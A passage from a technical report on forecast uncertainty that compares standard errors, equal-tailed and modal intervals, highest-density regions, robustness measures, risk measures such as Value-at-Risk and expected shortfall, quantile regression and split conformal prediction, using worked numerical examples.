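The length of an equal-tailed interval, like the standard error, depends on the scale of measurement, so the choice of scale can change which forecast ranks as more reliable. Suppose the logarithm of one house's price has a standard deviation of 0.10 around a median price of $200,000, and the logarithm of another's has a standard deviation of 0.05 around $1,000,000. The 90% intervals are $66,000 and $165,000 long, so the cheaper house has the more reliable forecast in dollars, but its forecast is about half as reliable in percentage terms. A lender worried about total losses would use dollars, while someone comparing the quality of valuations would probably use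 logarithms.

### The modal interval

A forecaster can choose a probability and report the shortest interval that contains it, or choose a length and report the interval of that length with the highest probability, which is how Brehmer and Gneiting define the modal interval. For the exponential wait, the modal interval of length 1 hour runs from 0 to 1 hour and has probability 63%. If a modal interval contains exactly 90% of the probability, it is also a shortest 90% interval.

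Yao and colleagues use "modal interval" for the shortest interval with a given probability, which they note other authors have called the shorth, the highest density interval and the shortest prediction interval. In this report, "modal interval" always means the interval of fixed length.

Modal intervals all have the same length, so a forecast's reliability can be measured by the probability inside the interval but not by its length. This measure suits a user with a fixed tolerance, such as a delivery company that promises a two-hour window and wants to know how often it will keep the promise.

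With skewed outcomes, the best place for such a window is often far from the mean. Zhou and Huang (2019), in *Parametric mode regression for bounded responses*, studied cognitive test scores, which have fixed limits and are typically skewed. They cite a finding by Yao and Li that, for a given width, prediction intervals based on the mode (the most likely value) tend to have higher coverage than those based on the mean. In the lognormal example, a window of length 2 covers 50% of outcomes if centred on the mean and 62% if centred on the mode, 0.37, even though nearly a third of the window is then below zero. The modal interval, from 0.07 to 2.07, covers 76%.

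### Two peaks

Each of these intervals is a single unbroken range, which is a disadvantage when the likely values are in separate places. Suppose a forecaster thinks an outcome is equally likely to come from either of two normal distributions, centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcome will almost certainly be close to −3 or 3.

The mean is 0, a value that almost never occurs. The variance is 3² + 0.25² = 9.06, nearly all of it from the distance between the peaks, so σ is 3.01. A range of ±1σ covers 52% of outcomes because its ends fall almost exactly on the two peaks. Narrowing the range to ±0.8σ reduces coverage to 1%, and widening it to ±1.2σ raises coverage to 99%.

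Models that assume a normal distribution routinely produce this kind of forecast. The normal distribution that gives two-peaked data the highest probability has the same mean and variance as the data, so its peak is in the empty middle. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, calls this the "Ghost Value" pathology and notes that the distance between the peaks inflates the predicted variance. The paper's practical example is the time people spend watching a recommended video, which has several peaks because viewers behave in distinct ways. For instance, some might leave within seconds while others watch to the end.

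A normal forecast with σ = 3.01 has a 90% interval of length 9.90, which would contain practically every outcome of the two-peaked distribution. The equal-tailed 90% interval of the two-peaked distribution runs from −3.32 to 3.32, a length of 6.64. It is a third shorter and has the right coverage, but 60% of its length, from −2 to 2, contains only about one outcome in 32,000.

Choosing the shortest interval instead does not help, because at the 90% level it is the same interval. Any single interval with more than half of the probability has to include part of both peaks and everything between them. At the 45% level, the shortest interval has length 0.82 and can sit on either peak. At the 55% level, its length is 6.06, so a small change in the level can make the forecast look seven times less reliable.

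Multiple peaks are a serious objection to the claim that interval length is the more robust measure, because they make a single interval misleading as well as the standard error. The equal-tailed 50% interval runs from −3 to 3. A normal distribution would need a standard deviation of 4.45 to have a 50% interval that long, so the interval exaggerates the spread even more than σ does. The interval does better than σ only above about the 70% level.

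A small second peak can make the equal-tailed interval less stable than the standard error. Suppose the main peak is at 0 and the second is at 6, each again with a standard deviation of 0.25. The table gives results for second peaks with probabilities of 4% and 6%. The last column uses a measure, introduced later, that allows separate pieces.

| Probability of second peak | σ | Equal-tailed 90% length | Smallest 90% region, total length |
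|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 6% | 1.45 | 6.16 | 1.01 |

Once the second peak holds more than 5% of the probability, the 95% quantile jumps across the gap and the 90% interval becomes six times as long, while the standard error rises by only 20%. Few forecasters can tell a 4% chance from a 6% chance, so the length of the 90% interval would be close to arbitrary in this case.

### Highest-density regions

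The obvious remedy is to allow gaps in the forecast region. A highest-density region of level 1−α is the smallest set of values with probability 1−α. One can find it by lowering a horizontal line across a graph of the density until the values where the density is above the line have total probability 1−α. In symbols, the region is {y : p(y) ≥ t}, where p is the density and t is the largest threshold for which the region has probability at least 1−α.

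No other set with the same probability is smaller than the highest-density region. Any other set would have to replace some values inside the region with values outside it, where the density is lower, so it would need a greater length of those values to make up the same probability.

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (Goring, Paoletti and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from Hyndman's *Computing and Graphing Highest Density Regions* (1996). O'Neill (2022) adds that, if the density is continuous, the region's boundaries are the points where the density equals the threshold. To calculate the region, Goring and colleagues evaluate the density at each point on a grid, sort the points from highest density to lowest, and add them in that order until the total probability reaches 1−α.

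For a distribution with one peak, the highest-density region is the shortest interval, so it depends on scale in the same way. For the distribution with peaks at −3 and 3, the 90% region has two pieces, from −3.41 to −2.59 and from 2.59 to 3.41, with a total length of 1.64. A comparison with normal distributions shows that the three measures give very different impressions of the same forecast.

| Measure | Value for the two-peaked forecast | Standard deviation of a normal forecast with the same value |
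|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| Equal-tailed 90% length | 6.64 | 2.02 |
| Total length of the 90% highest-density region | 1.64 | 0.50 |

The abstract of *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* recommends these regions because many modern time series models produce asymmetric or multi-peaked forecasts. R-bloggers' *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (2014) shows them applied to Nicholson's blowfly data. The forecasts have one peak for the first ten steps and two after that, when the 50% region splits into two bands on the graph. The bands show two separate ranges of likely values, whereas a standard error or a single interval would only show the forecast becoming less certain.

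### Total length or distance between peaks

Goring and colleagues go further and treat the total size of the region, which they call volume because outcomes can have several dimensions, as a measure of uncertainty. They argue that a forecaster is confident to the extent that a small region holds a large share of the probability, and that a measure of uncertainty should increase whenever the density becomes flatter. Their measure is meant for forecasts of the most likely value, for which they think the variance can greatly overstate uncertainty.

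The variance and the total length of the 90% region can move in opposite directions. Goring and colleagues describe a distribution with two sharp, distant peaks. Moving some of its probability into the centre flattens the density but tends to lower the variance. In the example with peaks at −3 and 3, suppose that 20% of the probability moves from the peaks and spreads evenly between −2 and 2. The standard error falls from 3.01 to 2.74, and the length of the equal-tailed 90% interval hardly changes, from 6.64 to 6.58, but the total length of the 90% region rises from 1.64 to 4.64. Goring and colleagues measure uncertainty by how close a density is to uniform, so they say the variance is wrong in such cases.

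But whether it is wrong depends on what the forecast is for. If the original two peaks are correct and the forecaster must name a single number, the best number depends on how much different errors matter.

| Number reported | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Chance of being within 0.5 of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.06 | 3.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 18.06 | 3.10 | 48% |

Someone who benefits only from being nearly right should report 3 (or −3) and ignore how far away the other peak is, because the chance of being within 0.5 of the reported peak would still be 48% if the peaks moved to −30 and 30. If losses instead grow with the square of the error, the forecaster should report 0, and moving the peaks would multiply the expected loss by about 100. The total length of the highest-density region would be 1.64 for both pairs of peaks.

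Total length is the right figure when the user's effort depends on how many values they must consider. If the numbers are in kilometres, a team searching a coastline for a wreck that lies in one of two bays has 1.64 km of shore to search and can skip the headland between them. The distance between the bays affects only the travel time. But a shop that must order stock before learning which of two levels demand will reach loses money almost entirely because of the gap between the levels, so knowing each level precisely is of little use.

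The total length also fails when outcomes are concentrated on exact values. If a contract is equally likely to pay nothing or $1 million, the two possible outcomes have a total length of zero, the same as a forecast with no uncertainty, even though the standard error is $500,000. Goring and colleagues accept that their measure can be zero in such cases, and they exclude distributions with positive probability at single points from their theory.

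Using total length also requires choosing a level. Goring and colleagues compare two distributions for a proportion between 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is U-shaped, with high density near both ends, and Beta(2, 2) is a dome with its peak at 0.5. The U shape might describe the fraction of a video that someone will watch.

| Measure | U-shaped | Dome-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.35 | 0.22 |
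| Equal-tailed 50% length | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Total length of 50% highest-density region | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Total length of 90% highest-density region | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Judged by total interval length, the U-shaped forecast is more certain than the dome-shaped one at the 50% level but less certain at 90%. Goring and colleagues find that it is slightly more certain when length is averaged over all levels (0.363 against 0.375), whereas the dome-shaped forecast is much more certain when judged by variance.

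The U shape also produces the worst possible equal-tailed interval. At the 50% level, this interval runs from 0.15 to 0.85, while the highest-density region covers the two ends, from 0 to 0.15 and from 0.85 to 1. The equal-tailed interval has correct coverage, but it contains the half of the outcomes that are spread most thinly.

For a forecast with several peaks, a useful report lists each piece of the region with its probability. From "45% between −3.41 and −2.59, and 45% between 2.59 and 3.41", a reader can work out both the total length and the distance between the peaks. A small peak still needs a separate mention. In the earlier example with a 6% chance of an outcome near 6, the 90% highest-density region covers only the main peak at 0, so its total length of 1.01 does not reflect the risk from the smaller peak, while the standard error of 1.45 does.

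### Equal variance on a sphere

When the outcome has several dimensions, two forecasts can have the same variance even if one is more concentrated than the other. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) give an example in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, where the outcomes lie on the surface of a sphere with radius 1. One forecast spreads the probability evenly over the whole surface, and the other divides it equally between two small caps at opposite poles. The paper is about choosing which cases a model should learn from next, and a common method is to pick those with the highest variance.

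They define the variance of a multidimensional outcome as its expected squared distance from the mean. Both forecasts are symmetric about the centre of the sphere, so their means lie there. Every point on the surface is at distance 1 from the centre, so both forecasts have variance 1, however small the caps are.

The regions that contain the outcome differ greatly in size. If each cap extends 10 degrees from its pole, the two caps cover 11% of a circle and 1.5% of an ordinary sphere. On a sphere in ten-dimensional space, they cover about one part in 27 million. Guilhoto and colleagues measure the difference by entropy, which for evenly spread outcomes is the logarithm of the region's size. They show that this difference grows without limit as the number of dimensions increases.

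Part of the failure comes from reducing the variance to one number. On the circle, the even forecast has a variance of 0.5 in each of the two directions, while the forecast with two caps has 0.99 along the line between the poles and 0.01 across it. Comparing the variance in each direction would therefore reveal the difference. But if two more caps are added halfway between the first pair, the variance is 0.5 in every direction, the same as for the even forecast, even though the four caps cover only 22% of the circle.

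## In what sense interval length is robust, and what it gives up

The examples so far mostly took the predictive distribution as known, but in practice a forecaster estimates it from past errors, some of which may be recorded wrongly. Rousseeuw (2019), in *Robust Statistics*, gives the logarithms of ten people's annual incomes. Nine lie between 9.52 and 10.47, or about $14,000 to $35,000, and the tenth is 15.21, or about $4 million. Including the tenth person raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to 1.68. The interquartile range (the length of the equal-tailed 50% interval), rescaled to match the standard deviation under normality, rises only from 0.13 to 0.17.

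The inflated standard deviation also makes the outlier that caused it harder to detect. The tenth income is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, within the usual cut-off of 3 for outliers, but it is 31 rescaled interquartile ranges from the median.

### Breakdown point and influence function

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of the observations whose replacement can make the estimate arbitrarily large. Replacing one observation is enough for the standard deviation, so its breakdown point in a sample of n observations is 1/n, which tends to 0 as the sample grows. The upper end of a 90% interval is the sample's 95% quantile, which becomes arbitrarily large only if about 5% of the observations are replaced with huge values. The breakdown point of the interval's length is therefore about 5% for a 90% interval, 25% for a 50% interval and 0.5% for a 99% interval.

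A 90% interval can tolerate up to 5% wrong values on one side, but even that may not be enough. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, concluded that 5% to 10% of the values in a data set are normally wrong. In a spot check of one clinic's medical data, 8% to 12% were wrong, and in a study of seismograph readings, 5% were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspect. If most such errors fell on one side, they could ruin a 90% interval but not a 50% interval. These figures are over fifty years old, but Hampel was already worried that computers were processing more and more data that no competent statistician had looked at.

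The breakdown point concerns large amounts of bad data. The influence function measures the effect of a very small amount, and Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. Let T(F) be the figure calculated from a distribution F, and let Δ_z be the distribution with all its probability at z. Then

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εΔ_z) − T(F)]/ε as ε → 0

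Adding one observation at z to a large sample of size n changes the estimate by about IF(z)/n.

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, derive this function for several measures of financial risk. For the standard deviation of a distribution with mean 0, it is (σ/2)[(z/σ)² − 1], which grows with the square of z. For the p-quantile q, it is p/f(q) when z is above q and −(1 − p)/f(q) when z is below, where f is the density. Subtracting the lower quantile's function from the upper quantile's gives the influence on interval length. If the distribution is symmetric, this is (1 − α)/f(q) for any z outside the interval and −α/f(q) for any z inside, where q is either end of the interval.

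The table applies these formulas to a 90% interval for a standard normal outcome. One forecaster calculates the length from two sample quantiles, and another multiplies the sample standard deviation s by 3.29.

| Added observation | Influence on length from quantiles | Influence on length from s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.97 | −1.64 |
| 2 | 8.73 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 8.73 | 13.2 |
| 10 | 8.73 | 163 |

In a sample of 1,000, an extra observation at 10 adds 0.16 to the length calculated from s and 0.009 to the length calculated from quantiles. An extra observation at 2, however, changes the quantile length more than the length calculated from s. Among observations outside the interval, the quantile length is less sensitive only to those more than about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean.

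Both forecasters report a prediction interval, but only one forecaster's interval has any protection against outliers. Cont and colleagues find the same pattern for financial losses. An outlier's influence is bounded for a quantile taken directly from the data, but it grows linearly with the outlier's size for a quantile calculated from a fitted Laplace distribution, and quadratically for one calculated from a fitted normal distribution. An interval's length is therefore robust only if the forecaster estimates the ends robustly, which Makarova did not do when calculating normal intervals for Cauchy data.

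### Robustness depends on the level

Suppose that a forecaster's past errors follow a standard normal distribution, but in 1% of the records someone has misplaced the decimal point and made the error ten times too large. The records are then a mixture of 99% N(0, 1) and 1% N(0, 10²). Their variance is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, so the standard deviation rises by 41%. The half-length k of the 90% interval solves

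0.99 P(|Z| > k) + 0.01 P(|Z| > k/10) = 0.10

where Z is standard normal. The solution is 1.68, only 2% above the correct 1.645. The last column of the table shows what happens if the mistake multiplies the error by 1,000 instead, as when someone enters dollars in a column meant for thousands of dollars.

| Measure | Clean data | 1% of errors × 10 | 1% of errors × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.41 | 100 |
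| 50% half-length | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 90% half-length | 1.64 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| 99% half-length | 2.58 | 3.03 | 4.15 |
| 99.5% half-length | 2.81 | 6.75 | 674 |

With errors ten times too large, the 99% interval lengthens by 18%, while the 99.5% interval lengthens by 140%, far more than the standard deviation does. A 99.5% interval leaves out only 0.5% of the records, so it has to include half of the bad ones, and its length essentially measures the mistakes. The 99% interval is the borderline case because it leaves out exactly as many records as are wrong. It keeps growing as the mistakes get larger, but very slowly.

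So the robustness of interval length depends on the interval's level. A forecaster who expects up to 1% of bad records on both sides can rely on the 90% length, but would do better with the standard deviation than with the 99.5% length.

When the extreme values are real, as in the similar mixture used earlier to illustrate heavy tails, the 90% interval is stable but doesn't reflect a danger that occurs once in a hundred forecasts. Rousseeuw concedes that all ten incomes might come from a single long-tailed or skewed distribution, and that only a much bigger sample could show whether they do. Hampel gives incomes as an example of data for which robust methods may be unsuitable, because incomes really do differ enormously. Someone has to judge whether the $4 million is a mistake, because neither interval length nor standard error can show that.

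### Sampling error in clean data

Estimates also vary from sample to sample when every record is correct. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is usually the average of its squared influence, divided by n. For the sample standard deviation this gives

Var(s) ≈ (μ₄ − σ⁴)/(4nσ²)

where μ₄ is the expected fourth power of the distance from the mean. For a sample quantile it gives p(1 − p)/(n f(q)²), and for the length of an equal-tailed interval from a symmetric distribution, α(1 − α)/(n f(q)²).

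When the errors are normal, μ₄ = 3σ⁴, so the variance of s is σ²/(2n). A 90% interval length calculated as 3.29s then has variance 5.41σ²/n, while a length calculated from two sample quantiles has variance 8.46σ²/n. The quantile method is more robust but only 64% as efficient in this case, so it needs 1.56 times as many observations for the same precision.

The advantage of s depends on the fourth moment. For Student's t distribution, μ₄ is finite only when the degrees of freedom ν exceed 4. With ν = 3, s still converges to σ, but more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate. The quantile formula requires only a positive, continuous density at q. The table compares each method with the best possible large-sample estimate of spread when the distribution's shape is known.

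| Shape | Standard deviation | 90% length from quantiles | 99% length from quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 64% | 28% |
| Student t, ν = 9 | 83% | 63% | 18% |
| Student t, ν = 5 | 40% | 59% | 13% |
| Student t, ν = 3 | 0% | 51% | 8% |

As the tails get heavier, the efficiency of the 90% length stays mediocre but steady, while that of the standard deviation falls sharply. The two are about equal at ν = 6, which is a realistic value. Hampel cites Jeffreys's analysis of nine long series of careful measurements, in which the errors resembled t distributions with about 5 to 9 degrees of freedom.

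Very small departures from normality can also reverse the ranking. Fisher pointed out in 1920 that the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation for normal data. Tukey later mixed in a few observations from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. Hampel reports that 0.18% of them is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient. In the same mixture, the 90% length becomes more efficient than the standard deviation at about 0.7%, a share few forecasters could detect.

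### Too few observations in the tails

The results in the 99% column are poor because f(q) is small far from the centre, and the variance formula divides by its square. For a power-law tail with exponent a, the relative standard error of an interval's end is about 1/(a√m), where m is the expected number of observations beyond that end. With 1,000 past errors and a = 3, about 50 lie beyond each end of the 90% interval and 5 beyond each end of the 99% interval, so the relative standard errors are about 5% and 15%.

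With 200 past errors, a forecaster can expect only one to fall beyond each end of the 99% interval. There is a 37% chance that none falls beyond the upper end, in which case even the largest past error underestimates that end.

When an analyst on a statistics mailing list asked how to obtain prediction intervals from a robust regression, Ripley (2015), in *prediction intervals for robust regression*, noted that robust methods are meant for long-tailed errors, but forecasters seldom have enough data to estimate how the tails behave. Ripley suggested assuming a long-tailed distribution and fitting it, especially if other samples support the choice. With a moderate sample, forecasters can estimate 50% or 90% intervals without assuming a shape for the distribution, but at 99% or above they often need an assumption about the tails, just as they would to convert a standard error into an interval.

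### Outcomes beyond the ends

A 90% interval would stay the same if every outcome above it moved ten times further away. Financial regulators have long argued about this property in Value-at-Risk, which is a quantile of a portfolio's loss, such as the loss that the portfolio has a 1% chance of exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that quantile. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes it as a remedy introduced because Value-at-Risk is insensitive to the size of extreme losses.

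Expected shortfall does respond to the far tail. In the decimal-point example, the average outcome above the 95% quantile rises from 2.06 to 2.70 when 1% of the errors are ten times larger, and to 82 when they are 1,000 times larger. But this sensitivity makes expected shortfall fragile if the large values are mistakes. Cont and colleagues examined 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives whose 99% Value-at-Risk was $8.9 million and whose expected shortfall was $9.3 million. By their formula, adding one scenario with a $20 million loss would raise the expected shortfall by 12%, and adding one with a $200 million loss would triple it. The Value-at-Risk would change by the same small amount in both cases.

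Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to treating this robustness as a reason to prefer quantiles. Under the classical definition, two distributions can count as close even if their tails are completely different, so a robust figure has to be almost insensitive to the tails. Even the ordinary mean is not robust in this sense. They replace the yes-or-no label with an index that runs from 0, for full sensitivity to the tail, to infinity, for classical robustness. Their objection is good, because a figure that barely reacts to a few huge values cannot also indicate the risk of rare disasters.

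Cont and colleagues propose one partial compromise, which is to average the quantiles over a range of levels that stops short of the extremes. They prove that this estimate is robust, but note that if the range starts below 1/n, the estimate is indistinguishable from expected shortfall in a sample of size n. With 1,000 observations, the range must therefore start above 0.1% to give much protection, and the average then leaves out the worst cases again.

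Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, still estimate expected shortfall but use a different estimator. They prove that it stays accurate even if someone maliciously alters a small proportion of the data, and it outperformed the usual tail average in their simulations. The fragility that Cont and colleagues found therefore comes partly from the usual estimator. A forecaster could report a 90% interval along with the average outcome beyond each end, provided those averages are finite.

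The choice of level also causes problems when people use the length to make decisions. Suppose a loan has a 4% chance of losing $100,000 and is otherwise repaid in full. The equal-tailed 90% interval for the loss has length zero, so a lender who wants short intervals would favour such loans. If the true chance is 6%, the length is $100,000. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) finds a more general version of this problem: in many simple optimisation problems, minimising Value-at-Risk generally leads to solutions that are not robust, while minimising expected shortfall generally leads to robust ones. Reporting lengths at several levels would reveal this loan's risk, since its 95% interval already has length $100,000.

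### Adding forecasts together

Variances of independent outcomes add, but no single rule combines their interval lengths. If two independent outcomes have prediction intervals of equal length, the interval for their total is 1.41 times as long when both outcomes are normal and twice as long when both are Cauchy.

The interval for a total can even be longer than the sum of the interval lengths for its two parts. Two independent loans of the kind just described each have a 90% interval of length zero, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the 90% interval for their total loss is $100,000 long. The standard deviation is $19,600 for each loan and $27,700 for the total, which is less than the sum of the two.

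A risk measure is subadditive if its value for a total never exceeds the sum of its values for the parts. The standard deviation is always subadditive, but Value-at-Risk sometimes is not. Cont and colleagues prove that if a risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles and is subadditive, its usual estimate from the data is not robust.

For large portfolios, the variance is often more useful than the interval length. If 1,000 independent forecasts each follow a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and variance 1, each has a 90% interval of length 2.72, as in the earlier table of distributions with equal variance. Their total is nearly normal, so its 90% interval has a length of about 3.29 × √1,000 = 104. Someone who had only the individual lengths and combined them as if the forecasts were normal would get 2.72 × √1,000 = 86.

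### Separating noise from model uncertainty

Forecasters often want to know whether more data would help. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, distinguish noise in the process that generates the data, which more data cannot reduce, from ignorance about the model's parameters, which more data can reduce in principle. The variance splits exactly along these lines. If w stands for the unknown parameters,

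Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, w)] + Var(E[Y | x, w])

The first term is the average noise, and the second is the disagreement between plausible models about the mean.

Suppose two equally plausible models each predict a normal outcome with standard deviation 1, but one puts the mean at −1 and the other at 1. The variance of the combined forecast is 2, with 1 from the noise and 1 from the disagreement between the means. Its 90% interval has length 4.57. The noise alone would give a length of 3.29 and the two means alone would give 2, but 4.57 is neither the sum of these lengths nor the square root of the sum of their squares.

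One could instead define model uncertainty as the extra length, here 4.57 − 3.29 = 1.28, but this difference can be negative. Suppose the forecaster gives 99% weight to a model that predicts N(0, 1) and 1% to one that predicts N(0, 10²). The average length of their 90% intervals is 3.59, but the 90% interval of the combined forecast has length 3.37.

The variance formula also has a weakness in this example, because its second term is zero when the models agree about the mean, even though one standard deviation is ten times the other. Entropy, used earlier to compare forecasts on a sphere, also splits into two parts, but its model term is positive whenever the plausible models predict different distributions. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the entropy split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise or as model uncertainty depending on the model and its inputs.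 For example, differences between house prices might look like noise until the data include the condition of each house.

A forecaster who publishes the whole predictive distribution does not have to choose between these summaries. Users can calculate a variance, an interval at any level or a tail average from it, and they can find the distribution of a total by repeatedly drawing one outcome from each forecast and adding them up. To separate noise from model uncertainty, they also need each plausible model's predictive distribution. But the far tail of a published distribution may still rest on an assumption, and a user who calculates a 99.9% interval from it cannot see how few observations support it.

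## Estimating intervals without assuming a shape

A forecaster could add the 5% and 95% quantiles of all past errors to every new forecast. This assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but it gives every interval the same length, so length cannot distinguish reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. The length would have to vary with the input x to do that. However, past data rarely contain more than one case with exactly the same x, so there is usually no sample at x from which to take quantiles.

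### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression estimates the conditional mean by minimising squared error. Koenker and Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978, which estimates a conditional quantile by minimising a different penalty, the pinball loss. For the p-quantile, the loss from reporting q when the outcome is y is

p(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − p)(q − y) otherwise.

At the 95% level, a report that is $10,000 too low costs 9,500 and a report that is $10,000 too high costs only 500, so it pays to report a high value. To see why the best report is exactly the quantile, suppose the forecaster raises q by a small amount d. This costs (1 − p)d if Y is at or below q and saves pd if Y is above it, so the expected loss changes by

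[(1 − p)P(Y ≤ q) − pP(Y > q)]d = [P(Y ≤ q) − p]d.

As q increases, the expected loss falls until q reaches the p-quantile and rises after that, so it is lowest at the quantile.

At p = 0.5 the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the median minimizes its expected value. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that forecasters can add quantile regression to almost any model, including a neural network, by replacing the squared error with the pinball loss. Fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles gives an equal-tailed 90% interval whose length depends on the input x.

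Like sample quantiles, fitted quantiles resist outliers in the outcome, but an error in the inputs, such as a mistyped floor area, can still distort the fit.

Fitted quantiles do not guarantee coverage in a finite sample. When *Conformalized Quantile Regression* compared methods on 11 data sets with a target of 90%, quantile neural networks covered 88.5% of outcomes on average, and quantile forests, which combine many decision trees, covered 92.6%. The paper also cites an experiment in which the coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the network's settings. Two separately fitted quantiles can also cross, which puts the lower end of the interval above the upper end, although this seldom happens with quantiles as far apart as 5% and 95%.

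### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage by measuring errors on cases that the model has not seen. The split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002, works as follows:

1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit any forecasting model to the training set.
3. Calculate the absolute error of the model's forecast for each calibration case.
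4. Multiply 1 − α by n + 1 and round up to get a whole number k. Let q be the k-th smallest of the absolute errors.
5. For a new case, report the forecast plus or minus q.

Suppose the calibration set contains nine houses. Six are ordinary, with valuation errors of $3,000, $6,000, $8,000, $11,000, $14,000 and $17,000. Three are unusual, with errors of $20,000, $48,000 and $72,000. For an 80% interval, k is 0.8 × (9 + 1) = 8, and the eighth smallest error is $48,000. If the model values a new house at $300,000, the interval is $252,000 to $348,000.

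The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Including the new house, there are ten errors, and if the new house is no different from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The interval contains the sale price whenever that rank is 8 or lower, which has probability 80%. In general, the coverage is at least 1−α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1−α + 1/(n + 1). This holds for any distribution of errors and any forecasting model, although a bad model will give long intervals.

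Higher coverage levels require more calibration cases. If k exceeds n, no calibration error is large enough and the interval has to be infinite. A finite 90% interval therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

The guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the forecaster might have drawn. Steinberger and Leeb point out that users often collect one sample and rely on it for many forecasts, so the coverage for that sample matters more to them. With nine calibration houses, the true coverage of the 80% intervals has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points across calibration sets. With 1,000 cases and 90% intervals, it is about 1 point.

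The assumption that the new case is "no different" is called exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but house prices in a rising market are not, because the newest sales tend to be the highest.

Cuonzo and Deliu describe a partial remedy by Gibbs and Candès for forecasts made in sequence. After each outcome, the procedure changes the miss rate used to set the next interval from α to α + γ(α* − e), where α* is the long-run target, e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 9.55% and a hit raises it to 10.05%. The share of misses converges to the target even if the data drift, but the procedure guarantees only that the share is within about 181/N of the target after N forecasts, or about 2 percentage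 points after 10,000 forecasts. The length of each interval also depends on recent hits and misses as well as on x, which makes it harder to compare forecasts from different dates.

### When every interval has the same length

In the house example, every interval is $96,000 long. That is far too long for ordinary houses, whose largest calibration error was $17,000, and probably too short for unusual ones. The average coverage is right, but a lender can't use interval length to tell which valuations are more reliable.

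*Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example in which the input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is normal with mean and standard deviation both equal to X. With unlimited data and a perfect estimate of the mean, the method above gives a 90% interval of length 1.95 at every value of X.

| Input x | Length from absolute errors | Its coverage at x | Length needed for 90% |
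|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 100% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 95% | 1.64 |
| 0.75 | 1.95 | 81% | 2.47 |
| 1 | 1.95 | 67% | 3.29 |

The fixed length is also inefficient. Intervals with 90% coverage at every x would average 1.64 in length. The fixed intervals are 18% longer than that and still have less than 90% coverage where the outcome is least predictable.

Using all the data to fit the model does not solve this problem. Steinberger and Leeb study a method that leaves out each case in turn, forecasts it from the others, and adds quantiles of the resulting errors to the new forecast. This method needs no separate calibration set, but it uses the same two quantiles at every input, so the interval length is still constant. The original form of conformal prediction, which refits the model for each candidate value of the new outcome, produces intervals whose lengths vary only slightly if the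 model is reasonably stable.

### Dividing errors by their predicted size

The oldest fix is the scaled-error method from the discussion of heavy tails, which sets the interval to the forecast plus or minus q·σ̂(x). The forecaster usually gets σ̂(x) by training a second model to predict the size of the error.

Suppose σ̂ is $10,000 for ordinary houses and $40,000 for unusual ones. The nine ratios of error to σ̂, in order, are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.8. The eighth is 1.7, so the 80% intervals are $34,000 long for ordinary houses and $136,000 long for unusual ones. The coverage guarantee still holds, because the argument about ranks applies to the ratios as well as to the errors.

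This uses the standard error again, but only as a scale, and σ̂ usually estimates the average absolute error rather than the square root of the variance. Ranking forecasts by interval length still gives the same order as ranking them by σ̂.

The scale is also hard to estimate well. To preserve the guarantee, the forecaster must train σ̂ without using the calibration set, which normally means using errors from the training set. These errors are too small, because the first model was fitted to reduce them. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, leaving hardly any error to train σ̂ on. And if the true noise is the same everywhere, the estimated differences in σ̂ are spurious and lengthen the intervals.

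### Correcting fitted quantiles

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) instead corrects fitted 5% and 95% quantiles. Each calibration case is scored by the distance from its outcome to the nearer end of the fitted interval, counted as positive if the outcome is outside the interval and negative if it is inside. If the fitted interval is $280,000 to $330,000, a sale at $341,000 scores $11,000 and a sale at $300,000 scores −$20,000. The k-th smallest score becomes the correction. If it is $6,000, both ends of every interval move outwards by that amount, and if it is negative, they move inwards.

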